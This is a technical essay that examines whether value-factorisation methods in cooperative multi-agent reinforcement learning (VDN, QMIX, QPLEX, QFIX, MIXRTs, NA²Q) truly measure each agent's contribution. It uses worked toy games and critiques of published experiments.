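MIXRTs replaces the neural networks with soft decision trees. An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right at every branching point. A soft tree computes a probability of going left from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the probability of reaching a given leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path. One set of trees, which also has a memory of earlier steps, computes the agents' utilities. A second set takes an agent's utility and the true state as inputs and produces a score $\phi_i$ for that agent. The scores become weights, and the weights combine the utilities:

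$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,Q_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\phi_j}}$$

The output is one weight per agent at each step. All the weights are positive and they sum to 1, so the joint value is a weighted average of the utilities. A weight here is not quite the gradient credit, because the utilities are among the inputs to the trees that set the weights. Raising one agent's utility therefore also shifts the weights. (The paper's proof that MIXRTs satisfies IGM treats the weights as fixed.)

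NA²Q adds terms for pairs of agents. It is a generalised additive model, a type of statistical model that makes a prediction by adding up separate curves, so that a person can plot and inspect each one:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_0(s) + \sum_{i} \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i,Q_j)$$

Each $f$ is a small neural network whose output never falls when a utility rises, which preserves IGM. The weights $\alpha$ come from an attention mechanism that compares a learned summary of the agents' histories with the true state. They are also positive and sum to 1, here over all the single and pair terms. The result is a contribution for each agent, $\alpha_i f_i(Q_i)$, and one for each pair. Three agents have six such terms and ten agents have 55. Liu and colleagues found that teams did better with terms for groups of three also included, but they stopped at pairs because larger groups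 are hard to plot.

Pair terms address a weakness of single scores. In the joint game from earlier, where two agents earn 8 together and nothing apart, one number per agent can't show that the reward depends on both together. NA²Q could in principle give each agent 0 alone and put the whole 8 in the pair's term. But it has no terms for groups larger than two, and a pair's term can also absorb an effect that one agent produces alone, so Liu and colleagues claim too much when they write that their method can exactly model "the contribution of any agent or coalition of agents" to the team's success.

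Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order. They first train a central network, the critic, to predict the joint value from every agent's observations and actions, with no requirement that it be a sum or a monotonic mixture. Then they divide its output using integrated gradients, a technique for explaining what a neural network's output depends on. It starts from a baseline input $b$, changes it gradually into the actual input $x$, and adds up how much of the change in the output $F$ is due to each input feature. Along a straight line, feature $j$'s share is

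$$c_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + u\,(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,du$$

and the shares sum to $F(x) - F(b)$.

A straight line is an arbitrary path, though in image recognition there is often no better one. Yang and colleagues point out that an episode of play provides a natural path, because it records how the observations and actions actually changed. Their baseline is the end of the episode, where no reward remains and the value is 0. The path runs from there back through every recorded step to the current one. An agent's share is the total over its own observation and action features. That share becomes the training target for the agent's utility, so each agent has its own target, unlike in VDN and QMIX.

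Yang and colleagues prove that the shares sum to the joint value. The shares between any two recorded steps sum to the change in the critic's output, and these changes add up along the whole path to the difference between the current value and 0. But many divisions have this property, and which one the method produces depends on the path.

A toy critic outputs $8\,x_1 x_2$, where $x_i$ is 1 while agent $i$ works and 0 otherwise. Both agents are working now, so the output is 8, and a straight-line path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each agent a share of 4. The shares change if the path instead follows a recorded episode backward from its end. If agent 2 stops first in that episode and agent 1 stops later, $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ is still 0, so the output stays at 0. Then $x_2$ changes to 1 and the output rises to 8, which gives agent 1 a share of 0 and agent 2 a share of 8. If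 the agents had stopped in the opposite order, their shares would be 8 and 0, even though their current work is the same.

### Checking the scores against the play

The MIXRTs and NA²Q papers support the claim that the scores are right mostly by comparing them with what a viewer can see in a few moments of play. One MIXRTs example is a StarCraft II battle with two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. At step 10, Zealots 0 and 2 are fighting and have weights of 0.233 and 0.226, while Zealot 1 is separated from the group and has a weight of 0.163. When Zealot 2 dies, its weight falls to the lowest in the team and its teammates' weights rise. In a larger battle, the Medivac, a flying unit that heals the others, has the highest weight early on.

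The order of these weights is plausible, but their sizes are harder to defend. Liu and colleagues say that Zealot 1 does not contribute to the team at step 10, yet its weight is 70% of Zealot 0's. All the weights are fairly close to 0.2, the equal share in a team of five. The formula also can't produce a weight of 0, the score that the Shapley value's dummy-player axiom requires for an agent that adds nothing. Because the weights sum to 1, the others have to rise in total when one falls, so the rise after Zealot 2's death is weak evidence that its teammates had started to contribute more.

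The clearest example for NA²Q comes from a foraging game in which some food is too large for one agent to collect. Agents 1 and 2 have individual weights of 0.02 and 0.03, but their pair has a weight of 0.10, which is consistent with the idea that they need each other. In a StarCraft battle, agents 1 and 3 surround an enemy together, and their pair's contribution is much higher than the other pairs'. Agent 2 has a high contribution of 1.089 while it is kiting (retreating from pursuing enemies while continuing to shoot).

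Over many battles, however, most of agent 2's contributions were negative. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it spent its time kiting and so tended to die early. Kiting now explains both a high score and a low one. Both explanations may be true, but an explanation that fits either result after the fact doesn't test the scores.

A better test would use a game where the right answer is known in advance. Turn, a small game that Liu and colleagues designed for contrastive identity-aware learning, comes close. Two agents take turns eating apples, and fences trap whichever agent is waiting. Only the free agent can score, so its credit should be higher. With Liu and colleagues' method, the two agents' gradient credits rose alternately, as expected, but with plain QMIX the trapped agent sometimes had the higher credit.

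This result is encouraging for their method, but they show the credits from one sampled episode. The method's extra training objective also rewards credits that are easy to tell apart by agent, whether or not those credits are correct. For QMIX, the result is a counterexample to the contribution reading, in a game simple enough to leave little doubt about who should get the credit.

The NA²Q paper also checks whether the curves that turn utilities into contributions are stable across training runs. The researchers trained ten models from different random starting points and recorded 32 battles with each. The curves were similar, with a standard deviation of 0.124. That is useful, since a score that changed completely between runs could hardly measure anything about the agents. But ten models with the same architecture and training objective can share the same error.

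### What the MIXRTs user study measured

Unusually, the MIXRTs paper also reports a study with human participants. Twenty people saw frames from StarCraft battles with the credits that MIXRTs, VDN or QMIX had assigned, without being told which method was used. They judged whether the credits were reasonable and rated them from 1 (misleading) to 5 (exceptionally helpful), with 22 frames per method. MIXRTs averaged 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00, and participants also needed the least time for MIXRTs.

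The study did not test whether the credits were accurate. The researchers had no independent measure of each agent's contribution, such as a difference reward from a rerun of the battle, so participants could compare the credits only with their own impression of the frame. A high credit for a unit firing at an enemy looks right even if the enemy was about to die anyway and the shot made no difference. The ratings are good evidence that people find MIXRTs' credits easier to understand than QMIX's, which is somewhat useful if the aim is to help people follow a battle.

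Liu and colleagues ran a more objective test on another part of MIXRTs, the trees' scores for how much each feature of an agent's observation matters to its decision. In the Stalker and Zealot battle, the team still won every time when the researchers blanked out the 10% of features with the lowest scores, but its win rate fell from 100% to 41% when they blanked out the top 10%. This shows that the scores identify features the agents rely on. A similar test of the agents' weights would disable the agent with the highest weight, then the one with the lowest, and compare how much the team's performance drops. The paper doesn't report such a test, so its strongest evidence of faithfulness covers the input features and doesn't extend to the credits.

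### From good teams to accurate shares

With so few direct checks, much of the case is an indirect argument that a split must credit the players who matter if it trains good teams. Suppose training credited the wrong player for a delivery in Fetch. That player would learn to repeat whatever it happened to be doing, and the player that made the delivery would be less likely to make another. A team trained like this should play badly. VDN's teams play well, so most of the credit must have gone to the right players.

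The separate game from earlier, where the agents do unrelated jobs worth 6 and 2, shows how training could enforce this. To predict all four possible team rewards with a sum, VDN has to learn that agent 1's work adds 6 and agent 2's adds 2. If it swapped these values, it would predict 2 instead of 6 when only agent 1 worked, and the loss would correct this.

Yang and colleagues argue that the key to coordination is allocating the reward signal correctly, and their main evidence is how often their teams win. In a StarCraft battle with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, Q-value Path Decomposition had a median win rate of 85% over 12 runs, against 16% for QMIX, though QMIX did slightly better in three easier battles. They also varied how finely they approximated the integral. With too few steps, training became unstable and the teams won less often, while 5 steps worked about as well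 as 10 or 25. They conclude that a more accurate decomposition trains better agents, but accuracy here means closeness to the exact integral, which itself depends on the choice of path.

Other results weaken the case for a link between accurate weights and good play. The MIXRTs paper compares mixers while keeping the agents' networks the same. With VDN's mixer, which always gives every agent a weight of 1, teams won 74%, 82% and 76% of games in three hard scenarios, compared with 69%, 88% and 79% with the mixing trees. Each difference is smaller than the variation between VDN's own runs. So if the weights are the shares, a team can do about as well without any information about them. Similarly, in the experiments on contrastive identity-aware learning, QMIX performed about as well when the researchers shuffled the order in which the utilities entered the mixer.

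A defender can reply that VDN's utility levels show each agent's share, as the Fetch plot suggests, and that its equal weights are irrelevant. This preserves the interpretation for VDN, but the defender can then no longer treat the weights as a general measure of contribution. The defender must also still assume, as the whole argument does, that a team can make good joint choices only if each agent's share is accurate. IGM requires only that each agent pick the right action from its own options, which an agent can do without an accurate measure of how much it matters compared with its teammates.

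## The case that utilities only rank an agent's actions

The papers that introduced these methods claim less for utilities than many later papers do. Sunehag and colleagues write that they do not constrain VDN's utilities to be action values for any particular reward. In the 2018 QMIX paper, Rashid and colleagues explain that each agent's function is strictly a utility, not a value, because "by itself it does not estimate an expected return", though they call it a value to keep the terminology simple. The same paper also interprets utilities as measures of individual contribution, so both interpretations date from the introduction of these methods.

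Sun, Lee and Lee (2021) explain in *DFAC Framework* that an agent's utility has no individual return to estimate because no agent has a reward of its own. Baisero and colleagues go further and describe an agent's utilities as "an ordering over actions, rather than any notion of expected performance". They add that nobody should expect a utility to approximate the agent's expected return, even in a well-trained team.

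A Shapley value measures contribution without being an expected return, so these caveats don't settle the question. The stronger argument is about whether training determines the utilities. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every solution that fits the data equally well. Suppose two sets of utilities produce the same joint values, but agent 1 has the higher utility in one set and agent 2 has it in the other. The loss depends on the utilities only through the joint value, so both sets have the same loss, and no amount of further data would distinguish them.

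### Moving value between agents in a sum

In the separate game, agent 1's work adds 6 to the team reward and agent 2's adds 2. VDN can fit this game exactly with either of these sets of utilities:

| Utilities | Agent 1 works | Agent 1 idles | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 idles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second set | 1 | −5 | 7 | 5 |

Both sets predict 8 if both agents work, 6 if only agent 1 works, 2 if only agent 2 works and 0 if both idle. The second set subtracts 5 from agent 1's utility and adds 5 to agent 2's, whatever either of them does. When both work, agent 1's utility is three times agent 2's in the first set but only a seventh of it in the second. In the second set, agent 2 has a utility of 5 even when it idles.

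In both sets, the utility of working is higher than that of idling by 6 for agent 1 and by 2 for agent 2. More generally, VDN's joint value doesn't change if we add a constant $c_i$ to all of each agent $i$'s utilities, as long as the constants sum to zero. The constants don't change the differences between an agent's own utilities, so they don't change which action it picks, but they can put the agents' utility levels in any order. This holds even when VDN fits a task badly, since the shift doesn't change any prediction.

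This freedom remains in longer tasks, because VDN's target includes the sum of the agents' best next-step utilities, and the constants cancel in that sum too. In independent Q-learning they don't cancel, because each agent has its own target. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 10 to all of an agent's utilities raises its predictions by 10 but its targets by only 9, and training gradually removes the excess.

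Rashid and colleagues also trained independent learners on their two-room game, with both agents acting at random during training. In the room that pays 0, 1, 1 or 8, one agent learned utilities of 0.50 for A and 4.50 for B, and the other learned 0.50 and 4.47. These are close to the actions' average payoffs against a random partner, which are 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The level of an independent learner's utility can therefore be interpreted on its own, unlike the level of a VDN utility.

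### Which shifts the agents' observations allow

The amount that moved between the agents' utilities above was constant, but it can vary during play if both agents observe the same changing signal. Suppose the separate game has a lamp that turns red or green at random and has no effect on the reward. If both agents see the lamp, VDN can use the first set of utilities on green and the second on red. The joint values are still exact, but the agent with the higher utility changes whenever the lamp does.

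This can't happen if only agent 1 sees the lamp. Agent 1's utility for working would drop from 6 to 1 on red, and agent 2's utility couldn't rise to make up for it, because agent 2 can't tell red from green.

The general rule for two agents follows from the same reasoning. Let $g_1(h_1)$ be the amount that a second solution adds to agent 1's utilities after history $h_1$, and let $g_2(h_2)$ be the same for agent 2. The two solutions give the same joint values only if

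$$g_1(h_1) + g_2(h_2) = 0$$

for every pair of histories that can occur together. If the agents' observations vary independently, any $h_1$ can occur with any $h_2$. Hold $h_2$ fixed and let $h_1$ vary. Then $g_1(h_1)$ has to equal $-g_2(h_2)$ every time, so it is a constant. If both agents see the full state, $g_1$ can be any function of the state, with $g_2$ as its negative. Between these extremes, the shift can depend on anything that both agents can work out from their own histories.

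The agents can always work out how many steps have passed, because their histories have the same length. A recurrent network that counts steps could therefore shift the utilities by an amount that depends on the step, even if the agents' observations are otherwise independent. Apart from such shifts, independent observations make changes in one agent's utility over time meaningful. If its utility rises by 5 between two situations, it rises by 5 in every other solution with the same joint values.

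This supports part of the evidence from Fetch, where each player's utility generally rises before its own pick-ups and deliveries. The players often see different parts of the map, and a shift by step number would add the same curve to every episode, while deliveries come at different times in each. So the possibility of moving value between players gives little reason to doubt the timing of the rises. The relative height of the two players' curves is open to doubt, because adding a constant can change it. In a game like Overcooked, a cooking simulation that Baisero and colleagues use as a test, every agent observes everything, so even the timing would be weak evidence.

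### Rescaling under a monotonic mixer

QMIX allows far more than constant shifts. Take the joint game, which pays 8 only if both agents work, and let each agent's utility be 1 for working and 0 for idling. This mixer reproduces all four payoffs and never falls when a utility rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = 8\,\max(0,\ Q_1 + Q_2 - 1)$$

When both agents work, each has a gradient credit of 8. Now multiply agent 1's utilities by 100 and have the mixer divide them by 100:

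$$Q_{\text{tot}} = 8\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{Q_1}{100} + Q_2 - 1\Big)$$

No joint value has changed, but agent 1's gradient credit has fallen from 8 to 0.08. Agent 1 now matters 100 times as much as agent 2 when measured by utility level and a hundredth as much when measured by gradient credit, even though the two agents have identical roles in the game. Agent 1's utility gap has also grown from 1 to 100, so the gaps are not fixed here, although they are in a sum.

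Any strictly increasing function $\varphi$ could replace the multiplication by 100. The agent's new utility is $\varphi(Q_1)$, and the new mixer first undoes $\varphi$ and then does what the old one did. The inverse of an increasing function is also increasing, so the new mixer is still monotonic. QMIX's mixer can be any such function in principle, since a large enough network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function. By the chain rule, the new gradient credit is

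$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial \varphi(Q_1)} = \frac{1}{\varphi'(Q_1)}\,\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_1}$$

and a suitable slope $\varphi'$ can turn any positive gradient credit into any other positive number.

Applying an increasing function to an agent's utilities does not change how they rank its actions. When Rashid and colleagues describe which joint values QMIX can represent, they require only that each agent's function rank its actions in the same order as the joint value does, whatever the size of the function's values.

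Other ways to extract a share from the mixer have the same problem. If we multiply each agent's utility by its gradient credit, the factor of 100 cancels, and the product is 8 for both agents before and after the rescaling. But if we add 10 to both of agent 1's utilities and have the mixer subtract 10, agent 1's product for working rises from 8 to 88.

MIXRTs makes the weights sum to 1, but this doesn't determine the weights either. In the separate game, equal weights of 0.5 fit the payoffs if the agents' utilities for working are 12 and 4, with 0 for idling. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 fit equally well if the utilities for working are 60 and about 2.22. In the second case, agent 1's weight is one ninth of agent 2's, even though agent 1's work is worth three times as much.

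Gradient credit would be a doubtful measure even if somebody settled the scale of the utilities. It describes the effect of a tiny change in a utility, but an agent can only switch from one action to another. In the joint game, the data determine the mixer's output when the utilities are 0 or 1 and leave it open in between. Another monotonic mixer with the same four outputs is

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = 8\,\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 2(Q_1 + Q_2 - 1))\big)$$

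This one is already flat when both agents work, so both gradient credits are 0, although the team would lose everything if either agent stopped. (In a task with many different observations, the utilities take many more values, which leaves less room for such differences.)

The utilities that Sun and colleagues report from a trained mixer show similar problems. They extended QMIX to predict the spread of returns as well as their average, and trained it on a version of the two-room game with random payoffs. At the first step, agent 1 chooses the room and agent 2's action has no effect. Agent 1's average utilities were 2.56 for the safe room and 3.58 for the other, while agent 2's were 2.66 and 2.65 for its two actions.

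The tiny gap correctly shows that agent 2's choice makes no difference. But if agent 1 picks the safe room, agent 2 has the higher utility level, even though only agent 1's choice matters. In the other room, the average payoffs are symmetric between the agents, yet the utility gap between B and A was 7.02 for agent 1 and 7.63 for agent 2. The mixer had learned nearly correct average payoffs for all four action combinations in that room.

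### Any utilities with the right best actions

With QPLEX and QFIX, which cover all joint values compatible with IGM, even less determines the utilities.

Both methods split an agent's utility into the level of its best action, $V_i$, and the amount $u_i$ by which the chosen action falls short of it:

$$V_i(h_i) = \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i,a_i'), \qquad u_i = Q_i(h_i,a_i) - V_i(h_i)$$

So $u_i$ is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for any worse one. *QPLEX* (2020) combines the two parts as

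$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \big[w_i(\mathbf{h})\,V_i(h_i) + b_i(\mathbf{h})\big] + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,w_i(\mathbf{h})\,u_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are positive and the $b_i$ can be any numbers. The first sum doesn't involve the actions, so IGM puts no constraint on it, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out. If we add 50 to all of an agent's utilities, $b_i$ can absorb the change. The weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the whole joint action, so the same shortfall by one agent can cost the team a little or a lot, depending on what its teammates do.

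Baisero and colleagues found much of this structure redundant. Their simpler form, on which they base QFIX, is

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,f(u_1,\dots,u_n) + b(\mathbf{h})$$

Here $w$ is positive, $b$ can be any function of the histories, and $f$ is 0 if every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise. The sum of the $u_i$ is one possible $f$.

To see how little this requires of the utilities, take any joint value and any utilities that pick out its best joint actions. The form can then reproduce the joint value exactly:

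1. Set $b(\mathbf{h})$ to the highest joint value available after those histories.
2. If every agent takes a best action, $f$ is 0 and the formula gives $b(\mathbf{h})$, which is correct.
3. For any other joint action, the joint value is below $b(\mathbf{h})$ and $f$ is negative. Set $w$ to the joint value minus $b(\mathbf{h})$, divided by $f$. This is one negative number divided by another, so $w$ is positive, as required.

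Baisero and colleagues use this argument to prove that their form covers every joint value compatible with IGM. The proof starts from a given set of utilities but uses only which actions are best under them.

In the separate game, for example, let both agents' utilities be 0 for working, and let idling have a utility of −1 for agent 1 and −100 for agent 2. With $f$ as the sum and $b = 8$, a weight of 0.02 gives $8 - 0.02 \times 100 = 6$ when only agent 1 works. A weight of 6 gives $8 - 6 \times 1 = 2$ when only agent 2 works, and a weight of $8/101$ gives 0 when both idle. The fit is perfect, but agent 2's utility gap is 100 times agent 1's, although agent 2's idling lowers the team outcome by 2 and agent 1's lowers it by 6.

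Even the ranking can be wrong for actions below the best one. Suppose agent 1 has a third action, helping a little, which adds 3. Its utilities could be 0 for working, −1 for idling and −5 for helping. When agent 2 works, weights of 6 on idling and 0.6 on helping turn these shortfalls into the correct losses of 6 and 3. The utilities wrongly rank idling above helping, but this does no harm as long as agent 1 can work. Describing utilities as an ordering over actions therefore overstates what they provide in QPLEX and QFIX, because the joint value determines only which actions are best.

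In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) drop the constraint on the mixer, so the joint value may fall when a utility rises. They show that infinitely many solutions then have zero loss, which they attribute to "inherent ambiguity in credit assignment". Some of these solutions give the wrong actions the highest utilities. They argue that training escapes from these wrong solutions if agents mostly take the actions they currently rate highest, because such solutions are unstable.

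Their proof of this doesn't work as stated. The loss is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it can't fall below zero, and a point where it equals zero can't be an unstable saddle point. Their experiments are better evidence. In one game, the team gets 12 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. Their method learned every payoff correctly, and both agents preferred A. The two agents have identical roles in this game, but the learned utilities for A were 8.1 for one and 7.4 for the other. Even if training reliably finds the best actions, as it did here, that doesn't determine the utility levels.

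A team can evidently learn good joint choices without a separate weight for each agent, which weakens the case for reading QPLEX's $\lambda_i$ as agent $i$'s share of the outcome. The simplest version of QFIX has a single weight $w$ for the whole team. Baisero and colleagues compared several versions of QFIX with QPLEX on nine StarCraft scenarios, with five training runs per scenario. The QFIX versions did about as well as QPLEX or slightly better, and trained more steadily. A version with a separate weight for each agent did about as well as the one with a single weight. In the battles between two teams of five Protoss units, the single-weight mixer had about 20,000 parameters and QPLEX's had 135,000.

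A detail of how these methods train makes gradient credit harder still to interpret. The version of QFIX that they recommend adds its correction to VDN's sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i + w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\sum_i u_i + b(\mathbf{h})$$

If $w$ is 3, a small increase in the utility of an action that is not the agent's best raises the joint value by four times as much, so the gradient credit is 4. But they stop gradients from passing through the $u_i$ during training, because this improves performance significantly, for reasons that they say nobody fully understands. The update then treats the gradient credit as 1 for every agent, as VDN does. The rate at which the joint value changes therefore differs from the rate that training uses, and a researcher has to choose which one to call the agent's credit.

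### When the mixer takes the state as input

In VDN, a shift in utilities can depend on the lamp only if both agents see it. QMIX removes this requirement because its mixing weights depend on the true state. Suppose only agent 1 sees the lamp, and the lamp is part of the state. Agent 1's utilities can be 100 times larger when the lamp is red, and the mixer can then divide them by 100, without any change to agent 2's utilities. Agent 1's utility would then vary with the lamp, even though the lamp has no effect on the team. A plot like the one from Fetch would therefore be weaker evidence that utilities measure contributions in QMIX than in VDN, even if the agents' observations varied independently.

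The theory behind QPLEX lets the weights depend on everything the agents have seen, but the usual implementations give the mixer only the current state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that QMIX and QPLEX still satisfy IGM in this form, but that QPLEX can no longer represent every joint value compatible with IGM. Such a mixer can undo a change in an agent's utility that depends on the state, but not one that depends on something the agent remembers and the state leaves out.

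Marchesini and colleagues also tested whether the mixer needs the state. They replaced it with random noise or a vector of zeros and retuned the settings. In a StarCraft-style battle, QPLEX's average return was 16.2 with the state, 18.0 with noise and 18.3 with zeros. QMIX's averages were 15.8, 14.5 and 14.7. With zeros, QMIX's mixer has the same weights in every state, so the weights can't reflect how an agent's contribution varies from one state to another. Yet QMIX's return was only about 7% lower with zeros than with the state.

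This result is from one scenario, and before the extra tuning, QMIX did much worse with noise. Rashid and colleagues had earlier found that QMIX needed both the state and a non-linear mixer to do well in battles with mixed unit types. But the state can help the mixer predict the team's return without helping it divide that return among agents. For example, a state-dependent bias can track how well the battle is going.

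### Whether training settles on one solution anyway

A defender of the contribution reading can accept all these proofs and reply that training doesn't pick a solution at random. Networks start from particular parameter values, agents often share one network, and designers may penalise large parameters. Sunehag and colleagues also expect their architecture to favour a split into simpler functions where one exists. A solution in which the agents' utilities swap whenever a lamp changes colour is possible, but it is needlessly complicated, and nothing in training favours it.

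This is a good reply to the strangest examples. Suppose VDN learns the separate game from a table of utilities that all start at 0. As in the Fetch update described earlier, every correction changes one of agent 1's utilities and one of agent 2's by the same amount, so the total of agent 1's two utilities always equals the total of agent 2's. Only one exact solution has this property, so anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same utilities: 5 for working and −1 for idling for agent 1, and 3 for working and 1 for idling for agent 2. A very small penalty on the squares of the utilities leads to the same solution.

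But the agents' difference rewards are 6 and 2, while their utilities for working are 5 and 3. The mismatch comes from the part of the team reward that neither agent's choice explains. If every combination of actions is equally common, the average team reward is 4, and each agent's utilities include half of it. Subtracting that 2 leaves 3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, which are their COMA advantages for working when each agent works half the time.

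The average is split equally because of where training starts. If the team gets a bonus of 10 whatever anyone does, training from 0 adds 5 to every utility, so agent 2 has a utility of 6 for idling. If agent 2's two utilities start at 8 and agent 1's start at 0, training on the original game ends at the second set in the table above, with 1 for agent 1's work and 7 for agent 2's.

The utilities also depend on irrelevant details of the action list. If agent 1 has two ways to idle that have the same effect, training from 0 gives utilities for working of 5.2 and 2.8 instead of 5 and 3, even though neither agent's work has changed.

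Sharing one network between the agents removes some of the freedom to shift utility from one agent to the other. If the network has no input identifying the agent, a constant added to one agent's utilities is also added to the other's, which changes the joint value. Together with independent observations, this fixes the utility levels in a two-agent sum, making it the best case for comparing the agents' levels. The bonus of 10 would still be split equally between the agents, because they can't treat it differently.

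Sharing can also fix the levels at the wrong values. In the separate game, no observations distinguish the agents, so one shared table has to give them the same utilities. If all four outcomes count equally, the best fit is 4 for working and 0 for idling. This solution is unique, but it assigns the same value to both agents' work when one's is worth 6 and the other's is worth 2. Designers often avoid this problem by giving the network each agent's identity as an extra input. Rashid and colleagues did this in the two-room game, and Sun, Lee and colleagues (2023) did it in a similar matrix game in *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With that input, the network can learn a different constant for each agent, so value can again be moved between them.

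For a mixer with weights, a penalty can fix the scale, but only by convention. Suppose an agent's work adds 8, which the model represents as a mixing weight times a utility gap. If the penalty is the sum of the squares of the weight and the gap, minimising it makes both about 2.83. If the designer penalises the mixing weight four times as heavily, the weight becomes 2 and the gap becomes 4, so a training setting has reduced the agent's gradient credit by 29%.

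Repeated training runs with the same settings, like the ten for NA²Q, therefore can't show whether such a number measures contribution. A better test would be to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the starting values, the penalty or the number of ways to idle, and see whether the agents' scores stay the same.

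## The case that utility gaps are counterfactual credits

When agents' utilities are summed, moving value from one agent to another doesn't change the gaps between each agent's utilities for its different actions. In the separate game, these gaps are 6 and 2, which are also the agents' difference rewards. This suggests a position between the two extremes, in which the utility levels may be arbitrary but the gaps measure what the team gains when an agent switches actions.

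The mathematics behind this position comes from *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which derives a formula for the utilities that VDN learns under certain conditions, including in games where a sum of per-agent utilities can't fit the payoffs exactly.

### What the best-fitting sum looks like

The analysis concerns an idealised VDN that learns in rounds from a fixed set of records. At the start of each round, it computes the usual target $y$ for every record from the previous round's utilities. It then finds the utilities whose sum comes closest to the targets in squared error. Ordinary training approximates this with many small corrections.

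In the simplest case, every agent sees the state $s$. If the agents in the records chose their actions independently and sometimes tried every action, the best-fitting utilities are

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_{i} w_i(s) = 0$$

The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ and its teammates act as they do in the data. The formula then subtracts $(n-1)/n$ of the overall average target from each agent's utility, because the sum over agents would otherwise include that average $n$ times instead of once. The last term, $w_i(s)$, allows levels to shift between agents.

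In the separate game with uniformly random actions, the team earns 8 or 6 when agent 1 works, depending on agent 2, for an average of 7. The overall average is 4, and half of that is 2. With $w_i$ set to zero, agent 1's utility for working is therefore $7 - 2 = 5$.

| | Average reward | Minus half the overall average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent 1 idles | 1 | 2 | −1 |
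| Agent 2 works | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 idles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gaps are 6 and 2, and the levels match those that VDN learns from a table of zeros.

The proof by Wang and colleagues uses matrix algebra, but a shorter argument is enough for the gaps. At the best fit, changing one of agent $i$'s utilities can't reduce the squared error. The errors must then average to zero over the records in which agent $i$ took $a_i$, which means that

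$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a_i] - \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}[Q_j(s,a_j) \mid s,a_i]$$

If the agents choose independently, agent $i$'s action carries no information about what its teammates did. The sum on the right is then the same for all of agent $i$'s actions, and it cancels when we subtract one utility from another:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,b_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid s,b_i]$$

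The utility gap between working and idling is the average target when the agent worked minus the average target when it idled. Much as in a randomised trial, the difference comes from the agent's own action, because its teammates behaved the same way on average in both sets of records.

An independent learner makes the same comparison, so in a one-step game VDN's gaps should equal those of independent learners trained on the same data. The two-room game roughly confirms this. In the room with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8, the independent learners' utilities were about 4 higher for B than for A, and the trained VDN's predictions imply gaps of about 4.2. VDN's advantage in longer tasks must come from its shared target, since it compares an agent's actions the same way independent learners do.

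### Why the formula is counterfactual

Wang and colleagues treat the behaviour in the data as a default policy. The overall average target is then the baseline when everyone follows the default, and a utility compares one agent's action with that baseline. They liken this to difference rewards and COMA, and call it "a powerful counterfactual credit assignment". The credit assignment is implicit because the comparison results from fitting a sum by least squares and isn't programmed into VDN.

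VDN's utility matches COMA's advantage closely but not exactly, because COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed at what they did on that occasion, while VDN averages over all their actions in the data. If the default policy is also the agents' current policy, VDN's utility is the average COMA advantage plus $1/n$ of the overall average target, apart from $w_i$.

The extra $1/n$ is easiest to see when every joint action earns the same reward. COMA then gives each agent 0, while VDN's formula gives each agent $1/n$ of the reward. If two agents always receive 10, each has a utility of $10 - 5 = 5$. Wang and colleagues consider VDN's result more meaningful because all of the team's reward should go to some agent. They add that a constant matters little to a policy-gradient method like COMA, but Q-learning needs it to predict values correctly.

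Q-learning requires the utilities to sum to 10 here, but that doesn't make 5 a measure of either agent's contribution. Neither agent's actions affected the reward, and $w_i$ could change the utilities from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 without changing any prediction. The utility gaps are 0, which agrees with COMA.

Utility gaps even measure contribution better than COMA in one respect. When an agent reliably takes the same action, its COMA advantage for that action shrinks towards zero, but its utility gap stays the same because the gap doesn't depend on how often the agent takes each action.

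### The same agent with different teammates

An agent's gap depends on how often its teammates take each action. Suppose agent 2 works with probability $p$. In the joint game, agent 1's work adds 8 only when agent 2 works, so agent 1's gap is $8p$. In the substitute game, agent 1's work adds 8 only when agent 2 idles, so the gap is $8(1-p)$.

| How often agent 2 works | Agent 1's gap, separate game | Joint game | Substitute game |
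|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 6 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

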